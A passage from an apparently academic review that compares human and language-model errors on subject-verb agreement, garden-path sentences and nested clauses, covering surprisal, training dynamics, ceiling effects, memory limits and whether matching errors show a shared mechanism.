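All the evidence in this section so far comes from English. Turk and Neu extended the comparison to German, Russian and Turkish by studying syncretism, where different grammatical forms of a word look the same, as with the German article "die". In English, "gardens" can be a subject or an object, but the possessive "elves'" can't be the subject of a verb. People make more agreement errors after "the statue in the elf's gardens" than after "the statue in the elves' garden".

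Turk and Neu also measured surprisal rather than errors, using a GPT-2-style model for each language. The figures below show how much a plural attractor lowered the surprisal of a wrong plural verb.

| Language | Effect of syncretism on attraction in people | Drop with syncretic form | Drop with distinct form |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | increases it | 2.01 | 0.54 |
| German | increases it | 0.60 | 0.66 |
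| Russian | increases it | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Turkish | none | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The English model matches people well. The German model showed attraction of nearly the same size with both forms. Turk and Neu acknowledge in their discussion that it underpredicts the human difference, although in their abstract they count German, like English, as a success. The German and Turkish models behaved almost identically, unlike speakers of the two languages.

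Even the match in Turkish is weak evidence. The two Turkish figures are smaller than their standard errors, 1.23 and 0.85, so the model may not have shown attraction at all. The Turkish test also differed from the others because the ambiguous form was on the subject noun, not the attractor.

Russian provides a more demanding test. The genitive singular "večerinki" ("of the party") is identical to the plural form used for subjects, while the genitive plural "večerinok" is not. Russian speakers make more errors after the singular than after the real plural, because the singular looks plural. The model's surprisal hardly differed between the two. Turk and Neu suggest that models are less affected than people by a chance resemblance between forms, or rely more on the rest of the sentence to distinguish them.

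They also measured how widely BERT-type models spread attention over the nouns when processing the verb, assuming that wider spread means more competition between possible subjects. The results were in the same direction for English but weak or inconclusive for the other languages.

### How attraction changes during training

Every result so far comes from a fully trained model, and the pattern can differ earlier in training. Michaelov and Arnett tested transformers with 14 to 410 million parameters at many points in training, with ten seeds for each size. They counted errors using winner-takes-all scoring. All the attractors were in prepositional phrases.

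At first, the models preferred whichever verb form was more common. Between about 128 and 512 training steps, they became sensitive to the noun directly before the verb. With "is" and "are", accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects, except when a singular attractor came before the verb. Accuracy fell sharply for singular subjects with a plural attractor. These changes partly cancelled out, so the average over all conditions initially moved little. Later, accuracy improved in every condition.

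With other verbs, the pattern was reversed. The bare form "admire" is more common than "admires", so the models started out biased toward the plural, and their performance then got worse on plural subjects with singular attractors. A researcher who tested a model during this phase could reach opposite conclusions about which attractors cause more errors, depending on whether the test used "is" and "are" or "admires" and "admire".

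Michaelov and Arnett think the models may first learn how common each word is, then which words follow each other, and then longer sequences. Results for verbs that the models split into two pieces, such as "admires", support this. The ending is a separate piece, so linking it to the noun requires looking back two pieces instead of one, and the same changes came later in training for these verbs. However, the analysis was exploratory, and a real but slowly growing ability to use context could produce the same order of changes.

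In these models, attractors in prepositional phrases interfered less with further training. Interference from relative clauses may be more persistent. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), a study of errors that persist through training, includes agreement across a noun in a relative clause. The suspected cause is again local, since the wrong verb fits the noun beside it, while the right verb agrees only with a noun further back.

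## When models make too few errors to compare

With two example sentences in its prompt, Chinchilla made almost no errors on the inner verb in PPP and SPP. The Italian students clearly found SPP harder than PPP, but Chinchilla's error rates in the two conditions differed by only one or two sentences out of 512, which is too few to show whether SPP was also harder for the model. Comparing errors by condition only works if both people and models make enough of them, and the strongest models often make too few on agreement tests.

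### Ceilings, floors and scales

A ceiling effect arises when accuracy is so close to 100% that differences in difficulty hardly show. A floor effect arises when accuracy is about as low as it can go. In a choice between two answers, that is usually 50%, the score expected from guessing, although people and models that systematically prefer the wrong answer can score much lower. A model that is nearly perfect in every condition, or guesses in every condition, shows no pattern across conditions.

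Detecting an effect also takes far more sentences when accuracy is near the ceiling. In this invented example, an attractor raises the error rate from three different starting points.

| Error rate without and with the attractor | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds | Sentences needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.3% | 0.2 | 1.10 | about 7,800 |
| 2% and 6% | 4 | 1.14 | about 370 |
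| 30% and 57% | 27 | 1.13 | about 50 |

The last column shows how many independent sentences would give an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Running 7,800 sentences through a model takes little compute, but the model would make only about 8 errors without the attractor and 23 with it. A few odd words could account for most of those errors.

Suppose the second row describes a model and the third describes people. The attractor's effect is almost seven times as large for people as for the model in percentage points, but practically equal in log-odds, because the odds of an error roughly triple in both cases. A researcher who tests for an interaction between attractor and type of participant will therefore find one in percentage points but not in log-odds.

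The right scale depends on how the errors arise. If the attractor weakens the evidence for the correct verb by a fixed amount, log-odds are a natural choice, and people and the model are equally susceptible. If the attractor instead sometimes determines the verb regardless of the other evidence, the relevant figure is the share of otherwise correct trials that it turns into errors, which is 4 out of 98 for the model (4%) and 27 out of 70 for people (39%). The four error rates fit both accounts.

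Some differences remain on any scale that keeps higher error rates above lower ones. For example, in short nested sentences, the Italian LSTM made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, while the English LSTM made more on the outer verb.

### A floor in the human data

Sentences outside agreement tests still cause many errors in both people and models. A garden-path sentence leads readers to a structure that a later word rules out. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first take "the deer" to be what the man hunted, but "ran" needs "the deer" as its subject. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, tested people and language models on such sentences with the question "Did the man hunt the deer?" and counted "yes" as an error.

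They compared each garden-path sentence with a reordered version that has no misleading structure, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". In some garden-path sentences, the noun was an unlikely object of the verb, as in "While the man hunted the child ran into the woods". Others had a verb that makes sense without an object, as in "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly". Each person saw one sentence and answered one question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and for Gemma 2 9B, a medium-sized open model from Google.

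| Type of sentence | People, garden path | People, reordered | Gemma, garden path | Gemma, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely object ("hunted the deer") | 13.3% | 19.8% | 14.9% | 22.4% |
| Unlikely object ("hunted the child") | 48.0% | 56.0% | 36.4% | 55.0% |
| No object needed ("washed the dog") | 30.4% | 63.7% | 20.3% | 46.2% |

Gemma's results resemble people's in every row. But in the first row, people's accuracy was near the floor even without a garden path, so the garden-path structure can't be the main reason for their errors. The answer key is partly responsible, because the strictly correct answer about the deer is "not necessarily", as Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge. If a man was hunting and a deer ran into the woods, it is reasonable to guess that he was hunting the deer. With "washed", the answer is plainly "no", and the garden path lowered people's accuracy by 33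 percentage points.

These results also show in real data that the choice of scale can reverse a comparison. The garden path raised people's error rate by 6.5 percentage points when the object was likely and by 8 when it was unlikely, so its effect was larger for unlikely objects. In log-odds, the increases were 0.48 and 0.32, which makes the effect larger for likely objects instead.

People's scores also depend on the procedure. In earlier experiments by Christianson and colleagues, participants each judged many sentences and were 86% accurate on the reordered "washed" type, compared with 63.7% here. Amouyal and colleagues suspect that the earlier participants adapted to the task.

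The best model, o1-preview, got 78% of the questions right. To check that the errors didn't come only from the questions, Amouyal and colleagues also asked models to split each sentence into two. A correct answer for the example is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all the models did this correctly for more than 90% of the reordered sentences and did worse on the garden paths. The researchers also had an image generator, DALL-E 3, draw the sentences. For the "washed" type, it drew 54% of the reordered sentences correctly but only 12.5% of the garden paths, often showing the boy washing the dog. The researchers didn't give people either of these tasks.

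### Seven difficult structures

Later in 2025, the same three researchers extended the comparison to seven structures and 31 models in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. They again collected one answer per person, 5,380 in total. Every difficult sentence had an easier baseline with nearly the same meaning or wording, such as "The chef which was hired last month worked overtime" for the last row of the table. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-5, so the figures are for its low-effort setting.

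| Difficult sentence | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5 on the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden path: "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." | 13.3% | 32% | 27% |
| Garden path: "The complex houses married soldiers." | 18.5% | 45% | 80% |
| Several negatives: "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." | 28.0% | 83% | 94% |
| Garden path: "The policeman saw the lights were off." | 29.7% | 45% | 53% |
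| Double nesting: "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." | 32.3% | 98% | 95% |
| Similar nouns: "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain." | 36.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Garden path: "The chef hired last month worked overtime." | 41.7% | 65% | 98% |

("Houses" is the verb in the second sentence. The third literally means that one can ignore any head injury, though most people take it to mean the opposite.)

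People averaged 28.3% over the seven structures, and no structure was much harder for them than the rest. GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on the four garden paths and 93.7% on the other three. The researchers conjecture that nesting and similar nouns strain working memory, which models have more of, while a garden path requires the reader to discard an interpretation already formed. They say this still needs testing. Extra reasoning largely removes the weakness, since GPT-5 at high effort scored about 88% on garden paths and 93% on the rest.

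A model's preference for one answer can look like skill or the lack of it. In the published examples, the correct answer is "no" for all four garden paths and for the similar nouns, and "yes" for the negatives. Gemma 3 1B, a small model, scored between 38% and 43% on the garden paths, 41% on the similar nouns and 65% on the negatives. A model that ignored the sentence and said "yes" about 60% of the time would score about the same. The instruction-tuned Llama 11B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 65.7% on garden paths and 33% on the negatives. It beat GPT-5 on garden paths, perhaps partly because it tended to answer "no". A simple bias can't explain people's answers, since they were usually wrong whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no".

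The researchers also ranked the structures by difficulty. OpenAI's o4-mini came closest to the human ranking, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93. This correlation compares only the order of the scores:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of structures and d is the difference between a structure's rank in people and in the model. o4-mini's ranking of the seven structures differs from the human one by two swaps of neighbours. One swap is between negatives and sentences like "the policeman saw the lights were off". People scored 28.0% and 29.7% on these, which is too close to establish which is harder. The same formula gives about 0.69 for GPT-5 at low effort.

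A rank correlation avoids the problem of scale, but it can be high even when accuracy differs greatly. On the sentences with similar nouns, o4-mini was right 99% of the time and people 36.9%. Among the open models, larger ones tended to have rankings of the structures closer to the human ranking, even where they were much more accurate than people.

### Why the gap appears in models of middling strength

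People did worse on the difficult sentences than on the matched baseline sentences, and the researchers asked which models did too. The results for sentences with similar nouns are typical.

| Model | Difficult sentence | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 35% | 32% |
| Llama 3B | 34% | 44% |
| Llama 11B | 82% | 90% |
| Llama 90B | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |

The smallest model can't reliably answer questions about even the easy baseline sentences, so its accuracy has little room to fall on the harder ones. The largest models do well on both versions. A gap appears only for models in between, which do well enough on the easy version and badly enough on the hard one. The researchers call this range the "sweet spot". It varies with the sentence structure, so a model can be too strong to show a gap on sentences with similar nouns and still show a large one on sentences with phrases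 like "the chef hired last month".

To test the idea, they looked for models that lacked the human-like gap even though a smaller and a larger model of the same family had it. For six of the seven structures, they found at most two such models among 28. They found more for the sentences about the man and the deer, where the gap in people was only about six points.

However, the researchers counted any difference in the right direction as human-like, no matter how small. GPT-4o met this standard on similar nouns with scores of 98% and 99%. Each version had only 24 sentences, so that difference is about a quarter of one sentence. Being "too strong" also doesn't explain every missing gap. On the sentences about the man and the deer, GPT-4.1 scored 40% on the garden path and 27% on the reordered version. Both scores were far below the ceiling, and the effect ran in the opposite direction to the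 human one.

If a researcher who wants errors to analyse picks a model because it does worse on the difficult sentences than on the easier ones, the selection guarantees that the model shares this gap with people, so the similarity isn't a discovery. The researcher needs to choose the model on one set of structures and compare it with people on another, or make finer predictions, such as which verb in the sentence will cause the errors.

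### How well the two tasks matched

People in both studies saw the words one at a time, while the models had the whole sentence available, so people may have made some errors because they forgot a word. Slow reading could have caused others, because a question left unanswered after five seconds counted as an error.

In the first study, though, people answered 95.4% of simple questions, such as "Did the deer run into the woods?", correctly under the same conditions, so the display and the time limit evidently didn't stop them from following the main event. These conditions may still cause errors with double nesting, where answering "Who did the student like?" depends on keeping track of three people after the sentence has disappeared. Letting some people reread the sentences, and reporting unanswered questions separately, would show how much of the difference between people and GPT-5 comes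 from the procedure.

The examples in the prompts may also have helped the models on the sentences with similar nouns. The prompts contained four sentences with questions and correct answers, and the researchers meant to leave out all seven structures. But one of the two sets of examples included "The doctor that the nurse called checked on the patient yesterday", which has the same structure as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain".

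### Measuring the size of the difference

One remedy is to measure surprisal, which can reveal a pattern even when a model makes almost no errors, as it did for von der Malsburg and Padó. Wilcox, Vani and Levy (2021), in *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans*, used both surprisal and error rates on the same sentences. Each of their sixteen sets of 20 to 25 items tested one point of grammar, such as agreement across a relative clause or the choice between "himself" and "themselves".

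Wilcox and colleagues had participants read each sentence in a "maze". At every step, participants saw two words and chose the one that continued the sentence, and the time they took served as a measure of difficulty. The wrong option is usually an English word that doesn't fit, but where the sentence itself becomes ungrammatical, neither word would fit. At those points, the researchers used an invented word as the alternative and told participants to choose the English one.

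They first scored only the direction of each difference. A model was right if it gave the ungrammatical version higher surprisal, and people were "consistent" if they took longer on it on average. By this standard, people and the four models did about equally well. Three of the models also tended to do well on the same sets as people, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.71.

Then they compared the sizes of the differences. For each model, they used the reaction times to estimate how many milliseconds one bit of surprisal adds. The estimate for GPT-2 was 12 milliseconds, so a word that is 5 bits more surprising should take 60 milliseconds longer. The predicted slowdowns were too small by an average of 95 milliseconds for GPT-2 and 126 for the worst model, a large LSTM. GPT-2's predictions would have to be four times as large to fall within the human margin of error in 90% of the tests, and those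 of the LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues trained would have to be 23 times as large.

The conversion from bits to milliseconds is a weak point. The large LSTM's rate was only 0.5 milliseconds per bit, so even a 20-bit difference would predict a delay of 10 milliseconds. Its poor result thus reflects how badly its surprisal tracked reaction times in general as much as its response to bad grammar. Reaction times can also show a floor effect. On agreement across an object relative clause ("The lawyers that the mayor hired is"), people were no more consistent than chance, so there was no human effect for a model to match.

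Models might underpredict slowdowns because people do something other than prediction when they misread a sentence, such as going back to repair its structure, or because people's predictions differ from the models'. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) examined the second possibility in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. At the word after the one that resolves the ambiguity, the smallest GPT-2 predicted only 7% to 19% of the human slowdown, depending on the type of garden path. They then trained it further so that its surprisal matched people's reading times, and it predicted 73% to 83% of the slowdown on new sentences with different critical words.

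The training also affected GPT-2's predictions for other kinds of sentences. After GPT-2 was trained on sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", the slowdown it predicted for "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm" rose from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds. It also became better at predicting reading times for ordinary texts, although it became worse at predicting the words themselves.

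But a model fitted to human reading times is weaker evidence than one that matches them after learning only from text. Yoshida and colleagues raise the concern that if researchers can train a model in any way they like, they may always be able to find one whose surprisal fits, and then no result could count against the theory that surprisal determines reading difficulty. To check this, they tried the same method on "the reporter that the senator attacked", where people slow down at the verb, probably because they have to retrieve "the reporter" from memory. The best model captured only 22% of that effect, so the method can't fit everything, at least not with this amount of data.

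### Sentences on which models disagree

When several models do well, researchers can also search for sentences that tell them apart. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the Limits of Natural Language Models for Predicting Human Language Judgments*, compared nine models, from simple counts of word pairs to GPT-2. They asked 100 people which of two eight-word sentences they were more likely to come across. On 90 random pairs of sentences from Reddit, any two models agreed 84.5% of the time on average, and the models, including the word-pair counts, predicted people's choices quite well and with similar accuracy.

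They then picked 360 "controversial" sentence pairs, ten for each pairing of models, in which one model favoured the first sentence and the other favoured the second. At least one of the two models must be wrong about which sentence people will choose, so they can't both score at the ceiling. The models differed clearly on these pairs, and GPT-2 and RoBERTa did best.

Golan and colleagues also created sentences by replacing words one at a time, looking for changes that lowered a sentence's probability under one model but not under another. They changed "This is why I will never understand boys" to "This is why I will never kiss boys", to which RoBERTa assigned a slightly higher probability than the original. All ten people who saw the pair chose the original. When people chose between originals and sentences altered in this way, every model predicted their choices less accurately than chance.

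This is a good way to choose between models, but it does little to explain why the best one succeeds. The search finds sentences on which the models disagree, and these rarely differ in just one grammatical feature. Golan and colleagues therefore had to look for explanations afterwards, for example by checking whether a model favoured sentences with rare words. One could restrict the search to a factorial design by looking among thousands of PSP sentences for those on which two models give opposite verbs. That would preserve the grammatical comparison, but it would still fail if both models got nearly every sentence right.

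### Weakening a model's memory

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) proposes changing the models instead of the test. Language models that predict text better also predict human reading times better, but only up to a point. Since about 2022, studies have found that stronger models predict reading times worse. Oh and Linzen attribute this to two kinds of memory.

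Language models have two memory advantages over people. The first is long-term memory for the training text. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3's training text had 15 trillion. A model can therefore predict "Tupelo" as Elvis Presley's birthplace when many readers can't. The second is short-term memory. A transformer can repeat a passage from thousands of words earlier almost perfectly. People read a passage faster the second time, but not as fast as they would if they remembered it word for word.

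Short-term memory matters more for agreement and nesting. The simplest way to limit it is to hide the earlier words. The resulting "lossy-context" surprisal is

−log p(w | f(context))

where w is the next word and f removes or distorts part of the context. If f keeps only the last two words, the model can no longer connect "son" with a verb ten words later. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022), in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, used limits of this kind, and as their title states, they brought the models closer to people.

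A fixed cut-off is crude, since people don't forget everything beyond the second word. In *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure*, Hahn, Futrell and colleagues (2022) gave a model limited memory and let it learn which words to keep so that the following words would be least surprising on average. Common words such as "that" or "who" are often good ones to forget, because the reader can usually guess them from the rest. But someone who forgets one "who" in a nested sentence beginning "the patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired" may expect one fewer verb, which would help explain why people accept the sentence with a verb missing.

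Hahn and colleagues' model made predictions that differed sharply from those of earlier theories. The researchers confirmed these predictions in two comprehension experiments in English and in sentence completions in English, Spanish and German. According to Oh and Linzen, this kind of forgetting also reduces the mismatch between models and people at the main verb of deeply nested sentences.

But too much memory can't fully explain how transformers differ from people. Oh and Linzen note that transformers show less agreement attraction than people do. Yet without a prompt, GPT-2 and Chinchilla both did worse than chance in PSP, although the inner subject was fully available to them. The LSTMs in Arehalli and Linzen's simulations had a much tighter memory than GPT-2 but reproduced no more of the human findings, so a memory limit has to be of the right kind to produce humanlike errors.

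Existing limits on models' memory mostly make words fade depending on how far back they are or how common they are. Oh and Linzen suggest models that forget whole phrases, or that confuse similar nouns when retrieving them. Even these models may be too simple, because people also choose what to ignore. Lappin describes an experiment by Jang and colleagues (2026) in which people and models rated sentences after seeing a picture. The picture moved the models' ratings towards the middle of the scale but had little or no such effect on people's ratings, apparently because people could ignore it.

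Adjustable memory also means that a model can again be fitted to the results it is supposed to explain. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that a memory limit explains reading times only if there are independent grounds for it. Tuning the limit to match the reading times would explain nothing. Hahn and colleagues' approach is better justified because their model's forgetting follows from a general principle and a fixed budget. A strict test for agreement errors would set the limit using a different task, such as how well people remember a short list of names after reading several more paragraphs, and keep it unchanged while the model processes the nested sentences.

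## When similar errors are evidence of a shared mechanism

If a network makes a certain pattern of errors because of how it works inside, and people turn out to make the same pattern, it is tempting to conclude that people work in the same way. For nested agreement, the argument would run as follows:

1. The Italian LSTM has only a small store for grammatical number (mechanism M).
2. When the two subjects differ in number, a system with such a store makes more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one (pattern E).
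3. People make more errors on the inner verb of those sentences.
4. Therefore people have such a store.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if all three premises are true, because something other than M could also produce E. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. An example is concluding that it has rained because the street is wet.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find this reasoning in research that compares networks with brains and behaviour. They argue that a model that works the way people do should match human data, but a model that matches human data may work differently. They illustrate this with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Opening one would not show how the other works. Philosophers call it multiple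 realizability when very different mechanisms can do the same job.

Guest and Martin also complain that researchers apply the rule that matching human data implies working as people do only when it favours the network. By that rule, a network that clearly doesn't work as people do could not have matched the data. Yet when a network mistakes a pattern of stripes for an object, researchers usually blame its training or design and modify it, but keep the conclusions they drew from earlier matches.

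Lakretz and colleagues are careful about inferring a shared mechanism. They used the network's mechanism as a reason to run an experiment on people, and they write that the differences they found between people and the network raise doubts about whether people use a similar mechanism.

### When a match does count

Scientists can rarely prove a mechanism deductively. They usually look for the best available explanation of the evidence, which philosophers call abduction or inference to the best explanation. Guest and Martin point out that abduction has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. They accept abduction only where researchers have good explanations to choose from, and they suspect that researchers studying networks and brains may not have them yet.

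Bayes' rule shows how much a match should count. If M and R are two rival mechanisms, then

P(M | E) / P(R | E) = [P(M) / P(R)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | R)]

A match between human and model errors is strong evidence of a shared mechanism when the pattern would be unlikely under every serious alternative explanation. Suppose a shared mechanism would make the pattern 95% likely. If a rival explanation would make it only 10% likely, observing the pattern multiplies the odds in favour of the shared mechanism by 9.5. If the rival would make it 80% likely, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.2.

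The prediction about the inner verb was surprising if distance causes errors, but theories of human sentence processing offer other alternatives.

The failed prediction, about the length of the inner dependency, also has to count. An experiment with one cell for each error rate would detect no interaction about 20% of the time if there were a true interaction of 15 percentage points, and 95% of the time if there were none. The null result therefore favours no interaction over one of 15 points by nearly five to one, which would outweigh a factor of 1.2 from the successful prediction.

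### What feature percolation predicts

Feature percolation is a theory of how an attractor's number reaches the verb. In "the key to the cabinets", it works like this:

1. Each noun has a number feature, singular for "key" and plural for "cabinets".
2. The main noun, "key", passes its feature up to the whole phrase, which becomes singular.
3. Occasionally, the plural feature of "cabinets" also moves up, first to "to the cabinets" and then to the whole phrase.
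4. The whole phrase now seems plural, and the speaker chooses "are".

An attractor should cause fewer errors the deeper it is in the phrase, because its feature has to move up more steps. If each wrong step had a probability of 30%, a feature would move up two steps 9% of the time and four steps less than 1% of the time. This explains why "presidents" causes more errors than "company" in "the threat to the presidents of the company", and why attractors in relative clauses cause fewer errors than those in prepositional phrases.

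Nested sentences are a problem for the theory. In "The sons that the girl loves avoid the farmer", "sons" is above the relative clause in the sentence's structure, so its plural feature would have to move down to interfere with "loves". Wagers and colleagues pointed out that percolation theories traditionally allow only upward movement. The singular feature of "girl" can move up and interfere with "avoid". Strictly applied, percolation therefore predicts that a number mismatch between the subjects will cause some errors on the outer verb and none on the inner one. But for the Italian students, the mismatch had a larger effect on the inner verb than on the outer one.

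Lakretz and colleagues also argue that the two subjects are far apart in the sentence structure, so they should interfere with each other less than the nouns in a phrase like "the key to the cabinets" do. But the students' error rates on inner verbs were higher than those in an earlier Italian study of prepositional phrases. This objection is weaker because the earlier study measured errors in speech, while the students were looking for errors in sentences they read.

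### What memory retrieval predicts

According to cue-based retrieval theories, a reader who reaches a verb searches memory for its subject. Lewis and Vasishth proposed the best-known version in 2005, building on a general theory of memory called ACT-R. Lakretz and colleagues explain it in their 2020 review, and its main steps are:

1. The reader stores the sentence in memory as separate chunks, each with features such as "subject" and "singular".
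2. A chunk becomes more active when the reader retrieves it and otherwise fades.
3. A new verb provides cues, such as "subject" and "plural", for finding the right chunk.
4. The chunks compete. The one that matches the most cues is the most likely to win, but noise and similar features can let another one win.
5. The reader connects the verb to the winner. If the winner is the wrong noun but has the verb's number, a wrong verb can seem correct.

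The PSP sentence "The sons that the girl next to the fathers love avoid the farmer" has an error on the inner verb. When readers reach "love", they have three nouns in memory.

| Noun | Subject of any verb | Subject of this clause | Plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| sons | yes | no | yes |
| girl | yes | yes | no |
| fathers | no | no | yes |

If the cues are "subject" and "plural", "sons" matches both and "girl" only one, so readers should often miss the error. If the cues are "subject of this clause" and "plural", each noun matches one, and the outcome depends on each cue's weight and how active each noun is. Arehalli and Linzen complain that, because of this freedom to choose cues, it is hard to tell when a retrieval theory seems to fail whether the theory is wrong or the researcher chose the wrong cues.

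The number of matching cues doesn't explain why the inner verb is harder than the outer one. If the error is on the outer verb instead ("The sons that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids the farmer"), "girl" matches both "subject" and "singular", so readers should have trouble there too. The difference comes from an extra retrieval at the inner verb, where the reader also has to find "sons" as the object of "loves". Lakretz and colleagues conclude that a retrieval account would predict more errors at the inner verb, though only new simulations could show how many.

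However, an extra retrieval should make the inner verb harder even when both subjects are singular. The students' result was more specific, since a mismatch in number raised their errors more on the inner verb than on the outer one. Retrieval theory could explain this if finding "sons" as the object makes a plural noun very active just when the reader checks the number of "loves". That is plausible, but it too needs a simulation. So the students' errors could come from a mechanism other than the network's, but retrieval theory hasn't passed the same test yet.

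Dependency locality theory measures the difficulty of linking a verb to an earlier noun by counting the nouns and verbs introduced since that noun, including the verb itself. In "The son that the girl next to the father loves avoids the farmer", the count is 2 for linking "loves" to "girl" and 3 for linking it to "son", a total of 5. The count for linking "avoids" to "son" is 4. The theory therefore correctly predicts that the inner verb is harder in long nested sentences. But the counts are the same whether the nouns are singular or plural, so the theory can't explain the effect of a mismatch in number. An interaction with grammatical number is therefore better evidence of a shared mechanism than a higher error rate on the inner verb alone.

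### Wrong predictions and wrong retrievals

The network makes its error when predicting the verb, while readers in the retrieval account predict correctly and err only when checking a verb that clashes with their prediction. A correct "loves" should therefore surprise readers if they wrongly expect "love", but cause no trouble if the retrieval account is right. In the experiments by Wagers and colleagues, a plural attractor made wrong verbs easier to read without making correct ones harder. This seems to favour retrieval, but surprisal can produce nearly the same result, as these invented probabilities show.

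| | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence, nouns match | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Simple sentence, nouns differ | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Change in surprisal | +0.1 bits | −3.3 bits |
| Nested sentence, subjects match | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Nested sentence, subjects differ | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| Change in surprisal | +1.2 bits | −2.6 bits |

The attractor moves the same amount of probability from the correct verb to the incorrect one in both sentences. In the nested sentence, this makes the correct verb clearly more surprising. In the simple sentence, the correct verb was much more probable to begin with, so its surprisal rises by only 0.1 bits, which an experiment could easily miss.

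Reading times on correct inner verbs would therefore be a better test than those in simple sentences. If a mismatch between the subjects slows people down even when the verb is correct, they probably made a wrong prediction. The Italian experiment can't show whether this happens, because nobody can trace the students' responses to correct sentences to a particular verb. People may also make both kinds of error, and Lakretz and colleagues suggest combining the two accounts.

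### Attention as a kind of retrieval

Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, connect retrieval theory with the attention mechanism of transformers. An attention head computes a query, a list of numbers, for the current word and a key, another list, for each word it can attend to. The weight on word j is

aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σ exp(q · kᵢ)

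where q · kⱼ is larger the better the query matches the key (leaving out a constant that scales the match). The query resembles a verb's retrieval cues, and the keys resemble the features of nouns in memory. A noun that resembles the subject can draw some of the weight away from it, much as similar chunks compete in memory.

Ryu and Lewis showed that GPT-2's surprisal at a wrong verb falls when a noun other than the subject matches the verb in number. People also read the wrong verb faster in this case. The same holds for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". Ryu and Lewis also used entropy (−Σ aⱼ log₂ aⱼ) to measure how widely attention spreads. If two nouns receive 90% and 10% of the attention, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and it rises to 0.97 bits at 60% and 40%, which indicates closer competition between the nouns.

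GPT-2 has many attention heads, and a researcher who looks through them all may find one that by chance behaves as the theory predicts. In *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, Timkey and Linzen (2023) avoided this problem by training a language model with a single head. The model learned to link verbs to their subjects without labelled examples. Measures based on its attention reproduced the interference from both meaning and grammatical structure found in a human experiment. Earlier retrieval models needed researchers to choose the relevant features by hand, so this model has fewer settings to adjust to fit the human data.

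Attention weights are better evidence of a shared mechanism than matching errors, because they let researchers compare a process inside the model with one in a psychological theory. But a large attention weight on a noun doesn't show that the noun caused an error. To show that, researchers would have to change the weight and see whether the model's choice of verb changes. Also, a transformer like GPT-2 calculates a verb's probability before it processes the verb, so attention from the verb back to the nouns can't affect that verb's surprisal. Surprisal may therefore correspond to prediction in people, and the verb's attention to retrieval. The evidence is also mostly from English, since the similar measure that Turk and Neu used gave no clear results in other languages.

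### What researchers want from the models

Lakretz and colleagues call language models a kind of "animal model" and a "hypothesis generator". The comparison with animals is helpful, but biologists have a reason to expect that a mouse's heart works much like a human one, because mice and people share ancestors, and we lack a similar reason for language models. Guest and Martin use melting points to explain why an inference from one case to another needs facts that justify it. We can measure the melting point of one sample of a chemical element and infer that of every other sample, but we can't do the same with a piece of wax, because waxes differ in composition.

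Networks and people have no common ancestor, so inferring a shared mechanism from their similar errors needs some other justification. Lakretz and colleagues point out that both take in words one at a time and process them in a parallel and distributed way, and that the network's success suggests it has learned a good deal about language. This makes the network's mechanism a hypothesis worth testing on people. In their 2020 review, they go further and propose treating language models as plausible models of human sentence processing. One advantage they see is that researchers don't have to assume a particular grammar or parsing procedure.

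Arehalli and Linzen value language models for their broad coverage, because each theory of agreement grew out of different findings. Effects of structural distance led to percolation theories, and the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences supported retrieval theories. A third theory, Marking and Morphing, explains why people use more plural verbs after "the gang on the motorcycles", a pattern that retrieval theories don't obviously predict.

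Some researchers change a network's architecture, training task or training text and check which changes make its errors more human-like, rather than trying to infer the mechanism from the network's units. A change that works suggests which conditions lead a learner to human-like processing. The network and the brain would then share similar pressures on learning, though their parts could still be quite different. So far, the results have been mixed.

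Lappin holds that language models often match or exceed human performance on language tasks but process language very differently from people. One example is an experiment by Jang and colleagues, in which a picture shifted models' ratings of sentences but hardly affected people's. Without a picture, the best model's ratings correlated at 0.89 with people's, which might suggest a similar process. When people read some text before the sentence, their ratings move towards the middle of the scale, so models seem to treat a picture much as people treat preceding text.

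Lappin explains the difference in ratings by proposing that models keep nearly everything in their context, whereas people have less memory and filter out what they don't need. The ratings show that people and models don't process pictures in the same way, but they don't show that memory is the reason. Inferring a particular difference in mechanism from behaviour is as risky as inferring a similarity.

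### Conditions for claiming a shared mechanism

In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) ask when a match with human behaviour justifies treating a model as an explanation of that behaviour. They think a match in a single model shows at most that an explanation is possible. They recommend focusing on conditions that distinguish between theories, trying more than one linking function, comparing models with simpler ones and with established psychological theories, and using ablation to find out which parts of a model matter.

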